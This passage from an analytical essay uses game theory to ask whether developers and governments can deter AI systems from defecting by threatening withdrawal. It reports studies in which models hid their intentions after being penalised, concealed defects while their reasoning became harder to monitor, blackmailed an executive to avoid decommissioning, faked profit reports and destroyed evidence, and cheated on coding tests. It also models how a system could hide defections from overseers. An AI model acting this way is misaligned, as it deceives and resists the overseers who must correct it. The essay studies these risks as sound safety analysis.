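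A later system might still learn that the government, as well as its developer, could withdraw it. Suppose it sees a 0.1 chance that its developer would withdraw it for a defection, well below the 0.4 needed to deter it. If it also saw an independent 0.35 chance that the government would order its withdrawal, the total chance of withdrawal would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.42, and it would comply. This could matter most for very valuable systems, because the government doesn't depend on their revenue as a developer does.

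However, a withdrawal can also harm the government that orders it. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were companies and agencies approved for access, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that its removal had weakened the cyber defences of American allies. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces came to rely on a model, officials might find it as hard to give up as its developer would.

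The government must also find out about the defection. It heard about the bypass within days of the launch because Amazon had tested a public product and had a reason to report what it found. If a system deceived engineers inside its developer's offices, no outside company would be there to tell the White House.

### Blocks in Italy and Asia

Other governments have blocked AI products for different reasons, usually within one country. These blocks show how firms respond, but they are not withdrawals in the sense used here, because most users kept the product.

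| Order | Main complaint | What the firm did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Use of personal data without a clear legal basis, and no age check | OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to training on personal data | ChatGPT returned after about four weeks |
| Italy against DeepSeek, January 2025 | Unclear handling of Italians' personal data | DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it | The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data |
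| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines against Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people, made without their consent | X restricted image-making to paying users, then barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing | All three countries had restored access by early February |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued both Italian orders, so they offer a small test of whether a regulator's record with one firm influences the next. OpenAI wanted Italian customers and made changes within a month. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had almost two years to learn from OpenAI's experience but still failed to satisfy the Garante. It had few assets in Italy that the Garante could reach, and probably little income there to lose. But a few weeks later it suspended new downloads in South Korea, then revised its privacy policy and returned in April. A regulator's record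 seems to matter less than how much the firm wants to stay in that market.

There is little evidence that the orders changed how other companies behaved. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the European Union until July 2023. The ChatGPT order may have made Google more careful, but Ireland's data protection authority had also questioned it directly. It is hard to tell how much the Grok blocks influenced even X, because British and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same week. It is harder to identify another company that changed its image generator because of the blocks.

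Regulators in these cases objected to how companies handled data or to what users could make a product do. No government appears to have taken a model off the market because the model deliberately defied its developer. Government withdrawals would therefore give a later AI system no more useful a precedent than developers' withdrawals do.

### Powers fixed in advance

The June order also had little law behind it. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized officials for then using the fastest and least accountable tool they had.

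That tool was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they didn't already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users receive only the model's answers, never its weights or code, and that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered every foreign national. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

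Anthropic still complied within five hours, so a threat of doubtful legality can work at least once. It would probably work less well on a company that expected to win in court and could wait for a ruling.

The European Union has a firmer legal basis for ordering withdrawals but much less of a record of doing so. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the Article 93 power to request a model's withdrawal, began only on 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have ordered any model off the market since. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €60 billion could be fined at most €1.8 billion. If withdrawing the model would cost it €5 billion and it cared only about money, it would rather pay one such fine. The Commission's threat,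 like a developer's threat to withdraw its own model, is therefore weakest for the most valuable models.

Members of the US Congress had several bills under discussion in early December 2026, none of them law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, Transformer described three that would each set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

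- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create national rules that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish information about their models, let outsiders audit them, report serious incidents and assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, has since put forward a revised version.
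- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Two narrower bills deal with practical obstacles. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The first would ensure that an overseer can withdraw a model, but not that the overseer would be willing to. The second may be the stronger deterrent because it would help the government learn of misconduct that no outsider had seen.

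A rule fixed in advance can replace part of a reputation. It lets a system or company estimate whether officials will detect a violation and apply the law, instead of guessing which goals the overseer would accept losses to pursue. Suppose officials detect half of all violations. If they are free to decide and withdraw the model in half of those cases, the chance of withdrawal is 0.25. If the law requires withdrawal and they obey it in 90% of those cases, the chance is 0.45, enough to deter a system that is deterred by any chance above 0.4. The first model to violate the rule faces that chance even if nobody has ever withdrawn a model.

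The rule has to name the conduct that triggers it, but the existing and proposed powers mostly refer to risk. Someone must then judge whether a risk is unacceptable, knowing what the model is worth. The Commission can accept commitments instead of ordering a withdrawal. In his letters to Anthropic, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, but did not say which changes would count.

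Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a common scale for how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A government that adopted such a scale would have less freedom to punish a company it disliked or spare one it depended on. But the companies drafting it would be helping to decide when they must withdraw their own products. The scale also covers only what users do to a model, so a developer or official would still have to decide case by case what to do about a system that deceived its developer without any user's help.

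## When would a reputation for withdrawal do harm?

In the cases described so far, the worst outcome was that later systems learned nothing from the withdrawals. But trying to build a reputation for resolve can also leave an overseer weaker, or its systems more dangerous, than if it had never tried.

### Running out of withdrawals

The chain-store game assumes that a chain can fight in the tenth town as easily as in the first, regardless of earlier losses. The political scientist Daniel Treisman dropped that assumption in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), where a state that fights one challenger has fewer resources left to fight the next. In a deterrence equilibrium, early challengers stay away because they expect the state to fight, and it would. In an appeasement equilibrium, the state gives in to early challengers to save its resources for later ones. If an early fight would leave the state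 with too few resources for later fights, appeasement is the only equilibrium.

Suppose a developer could lose $12 billion before its investors stopped it from giving up any more. It has an early system and plans a flagship that would cost $10 billion to withdraw. If withdrawing the early system costs $1 billion, the developer can afford to withdraw both, so deterrence is possible. Whether it happens depends on how the flagship would interpret the developer's tolerance of a defection by the early system. The developer has good reason to punish the early system if the flagship would take tolerance as weakness, but can let the defection pass if the flagship would take it as thrift.

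Now suppose withdrawing the early system costs $3 billion. The developer would have $9 billion left, too little to withdraw the flagship, and the flagship could defect knowing this. A developer that cared more about the flagship would therefore tolerate the early system's defection, no matter how resolved the developer was.

This conflicts with the earlier finding that a withdrawal must be expensive to be informative. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 0.5, an overseer had to lose at least $2.5 billion to make a $10 billion withdrawal believable enough. This developer can lose at most $2 billion and still keep its threat against the flagship, so any early withdrawal large enough to convince the flagship would exceed that limit.

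However, a developer that earns or raises enough money between the two cases avoids the problem. It can also say in advance which violations it will punish, so that later systems don't interpret its tolerance of minor ones as weakness. The problem is milder for a regulator, which spends little of its own money on a withdrawal order.

### Losing the company

A withdrawal could even put a developer out of business, since customers who move to a rival may not come back. Levine and Fudenberg had shown that a patient player can do well by being tough until challengers learn to expect it. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) studied games that the players' actions can end permanently, and showed that this guarantee fails if the player may not survive long enough to teach the challengers. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.1, up to three systems defected before the rest were convinced.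 A developer with a 70% chance of surviving each withdrawal would have a 34% chance of surviving all three.

Luo also found a condition under which a reputation can still work. Roughly, the player must expect to gain more by fighting, and deterring later challengers if it survives, than by always giving in. In his chain-store example, the chain gets 2 when a rival stays out, 1 when it gives in and 0 when it fights. If giving in is as safe as facing no challenge, the chain needs a better than 50% chance of surviving a fight, because it earns twice as much from deterrence as from giving in. A developer that earned only 10% more from compliant systems than from misbehaving ones would need a survival chance above 91%. The result holds only if challengers with the same beliefs always act alike. Without that restriction, Luo found equilibria in which the reputation fails even though the condition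 is met.

The risk of exit can also favour toughness, as in Luo's example, where a chain that gives in may lose its position to the rival. Suppose a developer has a 99% chance of surviving each period when its systems comply, but only a 90% chance when it tolerates defection. With the same payoffs, withdrawal is worthwhile even if the developer has only a 5% chance of surviving it, because a developer that always tolerates defection won't last long either. Resolve is therefore easier to sustain against misbehaviour that could ruin the company, such as a break-in that brings huge lawsuits, than against misbehaviour that customers barely notice. Anthropic's recovery from the June 2026 order also suggests that a developer can survive a withdrawal.

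If withdrawals ruin companies, they can leave the industry with a smaller share of resolved developers. Suppose 100 developers each have a misbehaving system, and only 20 are resolved enough to withdraw it. If half of those 20 go bankrupt as a result, only 10 of the remaining 90 developers are resolved, and the share falls from 20% to 11%. A rule requiring every developer to withdraw misbehaving systems would help, because customers could not escape a withdrawal by moving to a more tolerant rival.

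### Withdrawing harmless systems

An overseer that wants to look firm may start withdrawing systems that have done nothing wrong. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows how the wish to look good can destroy all the value of a relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the argument with a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Motorists know which repairs he chose for earlier customers, but not whether he chose correctly. He is probably honest and wants what the motorist wants, but he may be a crook who always replaces the engine.

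Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one −4, and there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is a crook. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a crook replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook. Motorists stay away once they put the chance above 40%, which happens after three replacements in a row. An honest mechanic who has just replaced two engines has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up, even if it needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away after two replacements, which gives him a reason to avoid the second. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, so a patient, honest mechanic earns almost nothing.

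A developer that investigates alarms about its AI systems could end up in the same position. Suppose half of the alarms are false and only the developer can tell which. Its business customers build products on these systems, so they want it to withdraw the ones that have really misbehaved and keep the rest. A careless developer would keep every system. Keeping a system after an alarm, like replacing an engine, is therefore often the right decision but makes the developer look bad. A careful developer that has just kept two harmless systems may withdraw a third to show that it isn't careless. Customers who foresee this have less reason to build on its systems.

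The full collapse can happen only if the audience can leave, which customers can do but AI systems can't. But withdrawing compliant systems also weakens deterrence. Suppose 90% of defecting systems and 30% of compliant ones set off an alarm, and systems believe there is a 0.5 probability that the developer is resolved. If a resolved developer would withdraw only the defecting systems that set off an alarm, defection raises a system's risk of withdrawal by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That is enough to deter a system that complies only when defection would raise its risk by at least 0.4. If a resolved developer would withdraw every system that sets off an alarm, it would withdraw more systems, but defection would raise the risk by only 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3, so the same system would defect.

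Ely and colleagues found that the problem disappears if customers can see the diagnosis as well as the repair, or if they think honest mechanics are common enough to begin with. It can also disappear if the mechanic gives each customer a gift large enough to make a visit worthwhile whatever the repair. An AI developer could similarly publish its evidence about each alarm, or compensate customers generously. Publication might not be enough, because the mechanic's problem persists if customers' information about whether the repair worked is even slightly unreliable.

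Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run objectives, as may be true of large customers that deal with a developer for years. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a market that can break down even with a long-lived customer, because an adviser who lacks expertise cares too much about seeming to have it. An overseer that couldn't tell guilty systems from harmless ones would face a similar temptation to appear expert.

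### Teaching systems to hide

An overseer can punish only the misbehaviour it discovers, so a system can avoid withdrawal either by complying or by hiding its misbehaviour. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) showed in *Deterrence and avoidance* that when offenders can hide, harsher punishment or stricter enforcement may increase crime.

A reputation for withdrawal can lead a system to hide its defection. Suppose a system gains 0.4 by defecting and loses 1 if it is withdrawn, so its threshold is 0.4. Its overseer discovers 90% of open defections but only 20% of hidden ones, and hiding takes effort worth 0.05 to the system. If the overseer withdraws every system it catches, open defection has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, but hidden defection has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.2 = +0.15. The system therefore defects and hides it. A better reputation can't prevent this, because the system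 is already certain that it will be withdrawn if discovered.

Deterrence works only if the chance of discovering a hidden defection, plus the payoff lost by hiding it, is at least b. If the sum is lower, better detection has to come before building a reputation for resolve.

Otherwise, the reputation may do harm. In this example, hiding is worth the effort only if the system sees at least about a 7% chance that discovery would lead to withdrawal. An overseer with a very weak reputation would therefore learn of 90% of defections, while one with a perfect reputation would learn of 20%. The second overseer would record over three-quarters less misbehaviour, although its systems defected just as often, and might well conclude that its reputation was working.

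*Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, found no parallels in its record to classical deterrence, where offenders anticipate a punishment, but did find parallels to restrictive deterrence, where offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. In one 2025 experiment, researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", and the models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

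Unlike a training penalty, withdrawal teaches the withdrawn system nothing, and its successors can only learn that it happened. But learning about a threat may be enough to make a system harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a model that concealed product defects. After training on documents about a monitor and a threat of shutdown, the model kept concealing them and its reasoning became harder to read, until further training reversed this.

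*Deviant Machines* recommends that developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. If an overseer withdraws a system because its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, later systems have an incentive to leave such plans out of their reasoning. The overseer could instead use the reasoning to decide what to investigate and punish only on other evidence, although a system that worked out that its reasoning prompted investigations might still hide its plans.

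Another approach is to make hiding harder in advance. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compared this with punishing concealment afterwards and found that advance measures, where feasible, reduce the incentive to conceal. For an AI system, such a measure might be a log it can't alter. In the example, raising the cost of hiding from 0.05 to 0.2 would deter the system, even if the overseer still discovered only 20% of hidden defections.

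Developers have the same incentive to hide incidents from a regulator. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a developer $1 billion, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering an unreported incident. If the regulator orders a withdrawal whenever it learns of an incident, reporting costs the developer $1 billion, while silence costs $300 million on average. A developer that cared only about money would report the incident only if doing so cost less than $300 million. But if the regulator is lenient about every reported incident, misconduct also costs developers less. The regulator could be stricter with developers that report, without discouraging reports, if it were more likely to catch those that don't.

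A developer may also avoid looking for misconduct. Anthropic searched its transcripts for further incidents, but a developer that had promised to withdraw any system it caught defecting would have much less reason to do so, because it would lose revenue if it found any. Outside investigators would not lose that revenue, so they would be a better choice to do the search.

### Nothing left to lose

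Punishment can also fail when a system cannot avoid it. A system that expects to be withdrawn whatever it does has nothing more to lose by defecting, and defecting might even help it stay in use.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises several experiments with models that faced removal. In one, Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them, and the models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In another simulation, financial agents that faced dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data to destroy the evidence, and denied it when questioned. These scenarios put models under extreme pressure, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But the experiments do show that the prospect of removal can provoke misconduct as well as prevent it.

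Milder pressure had less dramatic effects in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). The experiment gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the models that did, the cheating rate was 68% without pressure, 67% under a threat of shutdown, and 86% after repeated failure and criticism. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating in only one of them, from 97% to 75%. These breakdowns are exploratory, and the effects of pressure and auditing that Ozer and Nti had planned to test were not significant after statistical correction.

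The shutdown threat in that experiment pressured the models to succeed, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a threat of withdrawal for cheating. Telling the models in their instructions that the specification took priority over the tests was much simpler and worked better than any of these measures. With that instruction, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts.

A threat of withdrawal needs a matching promise to leave compliant systems in place, because only the extra risk from defecting deters a system. This promise is hard to keep because developers routinely retire even well-behaved models. Suppose defecting is worth as much to a system as three more months in service, and brings a 50% chance of immediate withdrawal. The threat deters the system only while it has at least six months left, because with less time the expected loss is smaller than the gain from defecting.

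The promise is also hard to believe, because a developer with a better model ready usually gains by retiring the old one, however well it has behaved. A guaranteed minimum period in service for each model would be more believable than a promise to keep the model indefinitely, because the developer would give up less by honoring the guarantee. Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models offers a different reassurance, but it also covers models that defect.

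Assurance can also prevent defection when a reputation for resolve does not. Nussim and Tabbach found that making lawful alternatives more valuable reduces both crime and attempts to hide it. In the earlier example, hidden defection was worth 0.15 to the system even though discovery meant certain withdrawal. If a guaranteed period in service made compliance worth 0.15 more, the system would no longer gain by defecting and hiding it. An overseer that withdrew harmless systems to look firm would destroy that assurance.

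### Closing a company as a warning

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction want a leading developer to close and announce that nobody knows how to make its technology safe. The announcement would be meant for governments and rival companies, which have heard developers warn about AI for years while continuing to build it. Supporters argue that a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to ignore. Its closure might also encourage other developers to slow down, since some say they would if their competitors did.

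A closure would be less persuasive if the company might have had other reasons to close. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a company has strong evidence of grave danger. If 20% of companies with such evidence would close, but only 1% of those without it, a closure raises the officials' estimate to about 69%. If the company was already falling behind its competitors, and 10% of companies in its position would close even without such evidence, the estimate rises only to about 18%. A prosperous market leader could therefore send the clearest warning, but it would also have the most to lose, and its shareholders might block the closure.

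Critics of withdrawal expect customers to move to rivals' products. Those rivals could also hire the company's researchers and advertise their own systems as safer. A government that valued the technology for military use might demand the model weights and pass them to another contractor. The company would also lose its influence over how others build AI, along with most of its own safety research. Supporters reply that this research is doing little to reduce the danger. Even if they are right, a closure would delay the danger only briefly unless governments acted before the rivals caught up.

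Officials and rivals may also suspect that a warning is a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing labs, each with private evidence about danger. A lab may distrust its rival's warning because the rival could gain by exaggerating. Selective disclosure worsens this distrust, and even compelling warnings can fail to produce joint action when labs fear losing their place in the race. A warning is most credible when the receiving lab is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

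A closure partly answers this suspicion, because a company that has left the race gains much less if its rivals slow down. But it shows only that the company believes the danger is real, and the company could be wrong. Closing would therefore achieve much less if the company didn't also publish evidence that rivals could check. A developer with such evidence could start by publishing it and stopping work on more powerful models, while continuing to sell its existing ones. This would be a weaker signal than closure, but the company would keep the income and staff to continue its safety research.

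Later AI systems would learn little about deterrence from a closure, because it would remove compliant and defecting systems alike.
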